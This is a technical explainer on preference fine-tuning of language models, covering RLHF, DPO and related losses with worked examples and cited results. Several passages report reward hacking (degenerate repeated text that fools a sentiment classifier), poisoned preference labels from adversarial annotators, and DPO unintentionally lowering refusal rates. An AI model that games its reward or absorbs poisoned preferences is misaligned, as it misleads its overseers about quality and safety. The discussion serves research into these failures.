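# Fine-tuning language models on preferences from discriminators and adversaries

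## What does it mean to fine-tune a model on preferences, and who can supply them?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and so to every possible response to a prompt. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, which makes it good at continuing documents but rather poor at answering questions. So they fine-tune it, which means training it again on a narrower set of data. The simplest kind, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability the model gives to example responses. Preference fine-tuning uses comparisons instead. A person or a program picks one of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the picked one more probable.

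Much of the machinery and vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and reward. Researchers call the model in training the policy, a rule that gives, for each prompt x, a probability π(y|x) to each response y. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one chosen and one rejected. As Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the chosen response need only be better than the rejected one, and both may be wrong.

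Comparisons are useful for tasks where nobody can write a program that checks the answer, such as summarising a text or writing a tactful letter. Most readers can still tell a better answer from a worse one, and with less effort than it takes to write one. Marks out of ten would in principle carry more information. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tried them in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an OpenAI project that built one of the early preference-trained language models. They stopped using marks because good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and the marks drifted as labellers adjusted to a changing model.

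### From choices to scores

A pile of choices is awkward to optimise, so the usual first step turns it into scores. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that the difference between two scores fixes the chance of preferring one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic curve. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

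A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number in place of the next word. They then train the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. This is logistic regression on score differences. If the network scores the chosen response 1 higher than the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.31, but if it scores the chosen response 1 lower, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient that corrects the scores is nearly three times as large.

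The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so the scores have no zero point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, points out that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt, and a different constant to those for the next, doesn't change any predicted preference. So if an answer to one prompt scores 4 and an answer to another scores 2, we can't tell from the scores which answer is better.

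People sometimes prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, typically because a different quality decides each comparison, and no single score can reproduce such a cycle. Annotators also disagree. Raheja and Pochhi's survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal which groups of annotators hold which tastes. Even when scores cannot match the preferences exactly, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) that the fit converges on the closest set of preferences that scores can express. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the result depends partly on which pairs the developers collected.

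### The RLHF objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model and then trains the policy against it. The policy should maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, the average score the reward model gives the policy's responses to sampled prompts. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the policy, usually taken just before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures this drift by taking the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under π_ref, then averaging over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of drift.

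The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this formula to avoid the need for a separate reward model, as Lambert explains. The formula also shows how far a given β lets the policy move from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for news summaries, with rewards scaled so that one unit was one standard deviation of the original model's scores. At that setting, one extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of a response by e^10, or about 22,000, at the optimum. Actual training runs stop short of the optimum, but the penalty still constrains the model only loosely.

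The KL penalty still matters a great deal, because it preserves some variety in the responses and keeps the policy near the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent. When they removed it in a test where the reward came from a classifier of positive reviews, the policy began to produce strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier scored highly. This is a crude case of reward hacking, in which the score rises without any improvement in quality. But according to Lambert, many developers now switch the penalty off when a program can verify the answers.

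Most of the optimising uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses, scores them, and compares the scores with a baseline predicted by a second network. It raises the probability of responses that scored above the baseline and lowers the probability of the rest, but stops adjusting a probability once it has moved a set fraction from its value at the start of the round. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the same limit without the second network. It samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 would get +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If all four score the same, the policy learns nothing from the reward on that prompt.

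The 2019 system already had most of these parts. Ziegler and colleagues started from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and asked labellers to pick the best of four responses. The Bradley–Terry formula extends naturally to such choices. They fitted a reward model to the picks and ran PPO with a KL penalty. For continuing a story cheerfully or with vivid description, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and labellers preferred the tuned model to the original 88% and 86% of the time, respectively. Summarising took up to 60,000 comparisons.

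### Fixed responses or fresh ones

Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, which may come from an old version of the policy or from another model. Online training keeps sampling responses from the policy as it changes. The terms are ambiguous because responses and labels need not be updated together. In what Ziegler and colleagues call offline data collection, PPO keeps generating new responses throughout training, but the human comparisons are all between responses from the original model.

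Stale comparisons are a problem because the reward model was trained on one kind of text and now has to score another. They made no visible difference on the storytelling tasks, where the policy needed to change little. On summaries, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons about two thirds of the time, although results varied considerably between training runs. But collecting comparisons during training meant that a bug anywhere halted the whole system, and that a careless labeller's choices could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting a batch of comparisons, training on it with the reward model frozen, and then collecting the next batch from the new policy.

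### Four suppliers of preferences

Nothing in the mathematics so far depends on who made the choices. The meaning of the result does.

Preference labels originally came from people, who marked which output was better. These labels are noisy. In the 2019 project, labellers chose the best of four outputs, so chance agreement would be 25%. Two of the researchers agreed about 60% of the time, while the hired labellers agreed with one another 38% of the time on cheerfulness and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts. Human labels are also expensive. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more as of 2026, and the cost of one from a strong language model at under a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model-made labels have low noise and high bias. For example, a model judge that favours its own style does so consistently, so averaging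 over more of its labels will not remove the bias.

A reward model predicts such a judgement. Developers build reward models to score millions of responses that no person will read, but any of those scores can be wrong.

Developers train a discriminator to tell reference answers, written by people or by a stronger model, from the policy's own output. Its score is an estimate of where a response came from. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026), the discriminator is a language model that outputs one letter, A for a reference answer and B for a generated one. If a response is in a valid format, the policy's reward is the probability the discriminator assigns to A.

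A discriminator is mathematically similar to a reward model. Pukdee and colleagues showed that if chosen responses come from one distribution and rejected responses come independently from another, the Bradley–Terry score that fits the data is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities under the two distributions. If the reference answers are the chosen responses and the policy's outputs are the rejected ones, the usual reward-model loss therefore produces a discriminator. Its score measures how much more typical a response is of the references than of the current policy. When the policy matches the references perfectly, the ratio is 1 for every response and the discriminator can do no better than chance, even though a person would still find some of those responses better than others.

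Output that more closely resembles the references can also be lower in quality. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, labellers preferred the tuned model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. A perfect discriminator would have favoured the reference in every pair. The labellers may not have been right either. The tuned model mostly copied whole sentences from its source, and the researchers suspected that hurried labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

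The fourth supplier is an adversary, who labels to serve an aim that the policy's failure or corruption would advance. Adversaries are hard to spot because they label honestly whenever doing so doesn't hinder that aim.

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk. Response A reads "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold." Response B is a friendly five-step guide that gives twelve minutes, long enough to set the yolk hard, and recommends a particular brand of egg timer. The four suppliers might label the pair like this:

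| Supplier | Picks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person who cooks | A | The time is right |
| A reward model fitted to comparisons that long, tidy answers usually won | B | It scores B higher by 1, a predicted 73% chance that people prefer B |
| A discriminator whose reference answers come from a terse cookbook | A | A is short, like the references |
| An adversary who works for the timer brand | B | B carries the advertisement |

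The person and the discriminator agree here only by luck. If A had said sixteen minutes in the same clipped style, the person would have objected, but the discriminator might not have. If the cookbook had been chattier, the discriminator could have picked B. A training algorithm that receives only the pair and the label can't distinguish the person's choice of A from the discriminator's, or an honest mistake from an advertisement.

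### Two kinds of adversarial training

Researchers use "adversarial" for two very different situations. In one, the developers deliberately build an opponent into training. A discriminator is such an opponent, since it improves by identifying the policy's outputs and the policy improves by avoiding detection. The developers control both models, so they can slow, pause or replace the discriminator. The labels that train it are correct by construction, because the system records which answers it generated and which came from the reference set. Problems can instead come from the competition between the two models. The discriminator may rely on length or formatting to tell the answers apart, or may become so accurate that every attempt by the policy receives nearly the same low reward.

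In the other situation, a hostile outsider, such as a paid annotator or a group of users, submits poisoned feedback. The developers do not control this opponent, may not know it exists, and cannot assume that the labels are true. Steadier optimisation does not help and may hurt, since a stable training run will learn a corrupted preference as accurately as a sound one.

An accident in the 2019 project gives some idea of how faithfully a fine-tuned model can reflect the preferences it is trained on. A coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy was trained towards whatever labellers liked least while still staying close to natural language. Labellers had been instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep during the run, and by the time they looked, the model answered every prompt, however innocent,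 with fluent, sexually explicit text.

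## How does direct preference optimisation work?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains only the policy, without RLHF's reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to write the reward in terms of the policy that maximises it, which turns the usual reward-model loss into a loss on the policy. The developer then adjusts the policy's weights to lower this loss on preference pairs, much as in ordinary supervised learning, and the policy doesn't have to generate anything during training.

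### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the policy that does best on the RLHF objective. For a single prompt x, that objective is

Σ π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

where the sum runs over every possible response y. Its exact solution is the reference model's distribution reweighted by the reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The normalising constant Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, so the new probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of π*:

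r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

To confirm that π* is optimal, put this expression into the objective in place of r. The reference model's probabilities cancel and leave

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy has no influence on the first term. The KL divergence cannot fall below zero, so the best possible policy is π* itself.

Nobody can build π* directly from this formula, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and has too many terms to compute. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of exactly 100 tokens, and Z(x) also includes responses of every other length.

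DPO avoids the sum by working with pairs. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it disappears on subtraction. The remaining terms are log-probabilities of two particular responses, which any language model can supply. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the policy in training, π, in the place of the unknown π* and fit it to the observed choices. The loss on one pair is

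L_DPO = −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)), where r̂(y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

This is the same logistic regression used to fit a reward model, except that the scores come from the policy's own probabilities. The implicit reward, r̂, is positive when a response is more likely under the policy than under the reference model, and negative when it is less likely.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can express any reward function up to a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the optimal policy. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved that DPO and RLHF share the same optimal policy even when no set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces the preferences exactly, provided the best-fitting scores are finite. In practice, training runs on limited data may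 not reach that policy.

The method takes little compute to run. Each step needs the log-probabilities of two responses under both the model being trained and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once, before training begins. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use.

### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the policy:

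∇L = −β · σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) · [∇log π(chosen|x) − ∇log π(rejected|x)]

Moving against this gradient raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor in σ scales the update. It is 0.5 when the two implicit rewards are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 3, and 0.95 when it is lower by 3. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly.

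DPO needs this weighting. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without it, the model's output could degenerate into nonsense. A log-probability has no lower limit, so a constant push against rejected responses can continue indefinitely, whereas DPO's push fades once a pair is well separated. The drawback is that a mislabelled pair gets almost the full weight, because a good policy will confidently rank it the opposite way to its label.

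"Wrongly" here refers to the implicit reward, which measures change from the reference model. A policy can rank two responses correctly by implicit reward and still be more likely to produce the rejected one, if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

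### A worked example

In this example, β = 0.1, and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected response −18. These are natural logarithms, so −20 means a probability of about two in a billion, which is normal for one exact wording among so many possible ones. The table shows the policy at the start of training, when it is identical to the reference model, and at two later points.

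| | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Implicit reward, chosen | Implicit reward, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −20 | −18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Earlier policy | −19 | −21 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| Later policy | −22 | −28 | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.371 |

As intended, the earlier policy makes the chosen response e^1, or about 2.7, times as likely as it is under the reference model, and the rejected response about 20 times less likely.

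The later policy has a lower loss, so it is better by DPO's standard, but the chosen response is about 7 times (e^2) less likely than at the start. The loss fell because the rejected response's probability fell much further, by a factor of about 22,000. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so adding the same number to both log-probabilities doesn't change it. Since probabilities sum to one, whatever probability these two responses lost has gone to other responses, which the pair gives no information about.

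### Likelihood displacement

Direct preference optimisation can lower the loss while the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, such as rewordings of the same answer, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

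Researchers had blamed the fall in the preferred answer's probability on small models, long responses or interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues ruled these out as necessary causes by training on a single prompt with one-token answers, in which the model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes".

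They attribute this to how a model represents words. The model has a vector for each token, and scores the token by taking the dot product of this vector and another that summarises the text so far. A DPO step moves the summary vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token.

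Suppose each vector has two entries, one for how negative a word is and one for how common it is as a reply. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1), with "No" labelled as preferred to "Never". "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), and a step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has overtaken both. This happens because "No" is less negative than "Never", so training on the comparison makes the model less negative.

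The same thing happened with safety training. Razin and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt. They labelled refusals as better than compliance, but for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the rate on held-out prompts fell by a similar amount. For the smaller Gemma-2B-IT, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

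To find the pairs responsible, they devised the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It sums the model's internal vectors over each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. On two general preference datasets, higher scores were associated with larger falls in the chosen responses' probability. A count of differing tokens did not predict these falls. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the collapse and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the chosen response's probability, also prevented the collapse but raised refusal rates less.

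How much displacement matters outside refusal training is uncertain. Razin and colleagues suggest that it is often benign, since DPO has improved many general assistants, but they could not say in general where the lost probability goes. The danger is greatest when both responses come from a model that already behaves well, as is usual after a few rounds of training on a model's own output.

Developers disagree about how alike the two responses should be. According to Lambert, the developers of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, included the model's own responses in training so that DPO would act on text the model produces. A year later, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a model about fifty times smaller, reasoning that a clear difference in quality matters more than the source of the text. Razin and colleagues'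 results give some support to the second approach, since pairs of dissimilar responses caused little displacement.

### IPO: a finite target for the gap

Several other methods keep DPO's basic idea and change one of its assumptions. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, drops the Bradley–Terry model. If everyone prefers one response to another, Bradley–Terry can match that only with an infinite difference in reward. DPO's optimum then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, however large β is, so the KL penalty has no effect. Most datasets contain only one label per pair, so every preference in them looks unanimous. Even with three labels per pair, a response that 80% of people prefer will win all three about half the time.

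RLHF has the same flaw in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the flaw affects RLHF less in practice because reward models underfit, which keeps their scores finite, and that DPO loses this accidental protection.

IPO maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response, minus a KL penalty with coefficient τ. A probability cannot exceed one, so the penalty always counts. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that this objective can also represent cyclic preferences. The loss on a pair is

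L_IPO = (log(π(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)) − log(π(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)) − 1/(2τ))²

Widening the gap always lowers the DPO loss, but the IPO loss is lowest when the gap equals a target, which is 5 when τ = 0.1. In the worked example, the earlier policy has a gap of 4 and an IPO loss of 1, and the later policy has a gap of 8 and an IPO loss of 9, so the earlier policy is better under IPO.

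Displacement can still happen under IPO. A policy with log-probabilities of −25 and −28 has a gap of exactly 5 and a loss of zero, although the chosen response is now about 150 times less likely than under the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO and DPO both control the ratio between the probabilities of two responses without constraining either probability on its own. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement under IPO.

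The target can also be too small to correct the reference model's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks a pair wrongly if the reference model favoured the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ). In the example, the reference model favours it by 2, so τ = 0.5, which sets a target of 1, would leave the policy more likely to write the worse answer than the better one.

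### KTO: single labels instead of pairs

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) does without pairs. Each training example is one response with a label of good or bad, the kind of feedback that a thumbs-up button collects. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. With s(y) = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the losses are

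Good response: λ_D · (1 − σ(β(s(y) − z₀)))

Bad response: λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − s(y))))

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. It serves as the baseline for judging each response, in place of the rejected response in DPO. Raising the probability of good responses in a crude way that moves the policy far from the reference model also raises z₀, so it gains little. Sampling enough responses to measure z₀ accurately would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch.

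KTO also treats hard examples differently. DPO makes its largest updates on the pairs the policy ranks most wrongly. KTO's updates are largest near the reference point and shrink in both directions, so it largely ignores a "good" response to which the policy assigns a very low probability. This limits the harm from wrong labels, but KTO also learns little from such examples when they are difficult but correct. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend DPO for preference pairs with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO for noisier pairs or for data originally labelled good or bad.

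The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. With one good example for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting λ_D between 10 and 15 and leaving λ_U at 1. In one test they discarded 90% of the good examples, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter model still beat its DPO counterpart. In another they kept one response per prompt from a dataset of conversations, which removed every pair and 72% of the data. KTO trained on the remainder had a win rate of 63%, against 60% for DPO trained on the full dataset, a difference within the margin of error.

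### SimPO and ORPO: no reference model

SimPO, from Meng and colleagues, changes what counts as the implicit reward. DPO rewards a rise in probability over the reference model, but a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities, with no reference model involved. SimPO therefore uses the policy's average log-probability per token:

L_SimPO = −log σ((β/|chosen|) · log π(chosen|x) − (β/|rejected|) · log π(rejected|x) − γ)

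Here |chosen| and |rejected| are the lengths in tokens, and γ is the margin by which the chosen response's score has to exceed the rejected one's. SimPO divides by length because each extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. A ten-token response with a total of −20 scores higher than a twenty-token response with −30, even though the longer one has the better average per token, −1.5 against −2. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model's text became longer and worse. SimPO still needs pairs of responses. It has no KL penalty, so it relies on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the policy close to the starting model, which was enough in their experiments.

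Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) removes the reference model and merges preference training with SFT. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began from a weakness of SFT. When they fine-tuned a small model on chosen responses alone, the rejected responses became more likely as well, because both kinds are replies in the same general style. ORPO keeps the SFT loss and adds a mild penalty for this side effect:

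L_ORPO = L_SFT(chosen) + λ · (−log σ(log(odds(chosen) / odds(rejected))))

The odds are P/(1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Hong and colleagues used values of λ between 0.1 and 0.25 on their larger models, so the SFT term dominates. ORPO needs pairs in which the chosen responses are good enough to imitate, because the SFT term trains the model to reproduce them. DPO can learn from a pair of poor responses as long as one is better than the other.

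The next table applies all five losses to the two policies in the worked example, with both responses assumed to be ten tokens long. The settings are typical: for IPO, τ = 0.1; for KTO, β = 0.1, equal weights and z₀ = 0, with the losses on the two responses added together; for SimPO, β = 2 and γ = 0.5; and for ORPO, λ = 0.1.

| Method | Change from DPO | Feedback | Loss, earlier policy | Loss, later policy |
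|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | Pairs | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| IPO | No Bradley–Terry model; finite target | Pairs | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| KTO | Judges each response against a shared reference point | Single good/bad labels | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| SimPO | No reference model; average per token; margin | Pairs | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| ORPO | No reference model or separate SFT stage | Pairs with a chosen response worth imitating | 1.96 | 2.24 |

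DPO, KTO and SimPO all assign the later policy a lower loss, which counts as an improvement. ORPO's loss rises because its SFT term directly penalises the fall in the chosen response's probability. IPO's loss rises only because the gap exceeded its target.

Researchers who compare these methods tend to find that their own performs best. Meng and colleagues, who invented SimPO, used each method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a standard preference dataset. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the trained models' chat responses against its own. The length-adjusted win rates were 21.5% for SimPO, 15.1% for DPO, 14.7% for ORPO, 13.1% for KTO and 11.8% for IPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues, who invented KTO, used nearly the same starting model and data but tested school mathematics. The model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of problems, compared with 40.0% for DPO and 36.5% for ORPO. Lambert judges that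 the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

### Which discriminator outputs fit which loss

The choice of loss matters more when the labels come from a discriminator, because a discriminator may output a ranking, a score or a yes/no label.

A ranking suits the four pair-based methods. Five ranked responses contain ten pairs, any of which can be used for training. Rafailov and colleagues also derived a version of DPO that takes a whole ranking at once, though Lambert notes that people seldom use it. KTO needs a cut-off between good and bad responses, which a ranking doesn't supply. The top response out of five bad ones is still bad, and labelling it good would train the model to produce more like it. Ethayarajh and colleagues took this risk when they split ordinary preference pairs, treating the preferred response as good and the other as bad.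 They called the assumption naive, but it worked well in their tests.

Scores are more flexible. Developers can turn them into pairs, as Meng and colleagues did by sampling five responses, scoring them with a reward model and pairing the highest with the lowest. This discards the size of the difference, so a pair with nearly equal scores counts as much as one with very different scores. DPO and IPO can keep that information by counting each pair in both directions, weighted by the probability of each preference. If a discriminator gives one response a 90% chance of being a reference answer and another 60%, their odds are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, a ratio of 6, so under the Bradley–Terry model the first should be preferred six times in seven. With that weighting and τ = 0.1, IPO's target gap falls from 5 to about 3.6. KTO can also use scores, by labelling everything above a threshold as good and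 giving extreme scores more weight. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that draws fresh responses from the policy and sets the threshold at the average score of the responses to the same prompt.

KTO trains directly on yes/no verdicts. The other four methods can use them only when a prompt has at least one accepted and one rejected response. If a strict discriminator accepts 10% of the policy's responses, two responses to a prompt will get different verdicts only 18% of the time, and DPO can't learn from the remaining prompts. KTO can use every response, but if the discriminator rejects them all, the policy learns only what to avoid. Developers can then add the reference answers as good examples.

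## Does direct preference optimisation do as well as RLHF?

In theory, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and RLHF lead to the same policy under fairly broad conditions. In experiments, RLHF has usually done better. But many of those experiments changed both the algorithm and the data, because RLHF trains on fresh responses from the policy while standard DPO trains on a fixed set. When DPO also trains on fresh responses, most of the gap disappears.

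### When the two methods are equivalent

The equivalence proofs by Rafailov, Gheshlaghi Azar and their colleagues assume that the policy can be any distribution over responses. Real models are more limited, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers them. A policy implicitly scores a response by the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to the response's tokens. If policies and reward models can express exactly the same scoring rules, and training finds the exact optimum, RLHF produces the same policy as direct training on the preference pairs. This is true for any number of pairs, however few of the possible responses they cover. The basic theorem replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. The version with a reference model also assumes that the policy can represent the best solution.

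Information theory seems to imply that RLHF can at best match DPO. A reward model learns about people's preferences only from the preference pairs, so it can't contain more information about those preferences than the pairs do. Using the reward model to label responses that the policy generates doesn't add any either.

However, two methods can share a solution that is bad. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, gave an example with three possible responses and a single preference pair, in which response 1 beats response 2:

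| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The RLHF policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives response 1 probability a and response 2 probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). It reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero and a is not. The policy can then put the remaining probability anywhere, including 0.9 on a response 3 that appears nowhere in the data. This can't happen under RLHF, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never produces. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) repeats the example and attributes the problem to DPO's fixed data, since the policy never generates response 3 during training.

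The contrast depends on the zero in the reference model's row. Language models give every response at least a tiny probability, so RLHF can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the reference model's probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the reward model scores the three responses 1, 0 and 2. The reward model ranks the training pair correctly but overrates response 3, which was not in its training data. With β = 0.1, the optimal RLHF policy gives response 3 a probability of 0.998.

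RLHF therefore offers protection in practice. A reward model may generalise sensibly to response 3, and if the policy starts to produce that response, both the reward model's score and the KL penalty apply to it. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

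### When the reference model disagrees with the labels

A poor reference model causes a different problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF policy makes each chosen response more likely than the rejected one. At the RLHF optimum,

log(π*(chosen|x) / π*(rejected|x)) = log(π_ref(chosen|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)) + (r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β

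so the reward difference has to outweigh the reference model's initial bias. In the worked example from the previous section, the reference model favours the rejected response by 2 in log-probability. With β = 0.1, a reward difference above 0.2 is enough to reverse that, and people need to prefer the chosen response only 55% of the time to produce such a difference. Long responses can be much harder. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the reference model might favour the rejected response by 50. Overcoming that takes a reward difference of 5, or 99.3% agreement among people.

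Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives when this condition fails, which seems too strong. The substitution that produces the DPO loss is valid whichever response the reference model favours, and with exact preference probabilities both methods still have the same optimum. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the RLHF optimum also favours the rejected response in these cases. The condition therefore determines whether either method ranks the pair correctly, more than whether the two methods agree.

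Yang and colleagues warn that DPO's updates weaken as the loss falls, whether or not the policy ranks the pair correctly yet. If the reference model's bias towards the rejected response is 2, the weight on a pair has dropped only from 0.5 to 0.45 by the time the policy is indifferent between the responses. If the bias is 50, the weight has dropped to 0.007, so training may stall before it corrects the ranking. They add a margin to the DPO loss to keep the updates strong. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model, this raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, from 28.9% to 32.6%. Their results table compares the new loss with other direct methods but not with RLHF.

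### Why RLHF might learn more from the same pairs

Swamy and colleagues also tested their theorem by training Pythia, a family of small open models, to write short summaries. They used the DPO loss in every run so that a difference between optimisers couldn't explain the results. The offline run used a fixed set of human preference pairs. For the online run, they fitted a reward model to the same pairs, initialising it from the same SFT model as the policy. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy and trained it to prefer the highest-scoring summary to the lowest-scoring one.

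According to the theorem, online and offline training should do equally well, but online training did clearly better with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The gap was 10 to 12 percentage points, and it stayed about the same when Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller fractions of the human data. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels. They considered five explanations and found evidence that none is sufficient.

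| Proposed explanation | Evidence that it is not enough |
|---|---|
| Feedback on the policy's own responses is more informative | The labels come from a reward model trained on the old pairs, so they contain no new information about preferences |
| DPO does a poor job of keeping the policy near the reference model | Both runs used the same regularisation, and in earlier experiments an added KL penalty did not completely close the gap |
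| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of samples barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models can make use of more varied data | An online round still helped when every training response came from a single policy |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which itself needs explaining |

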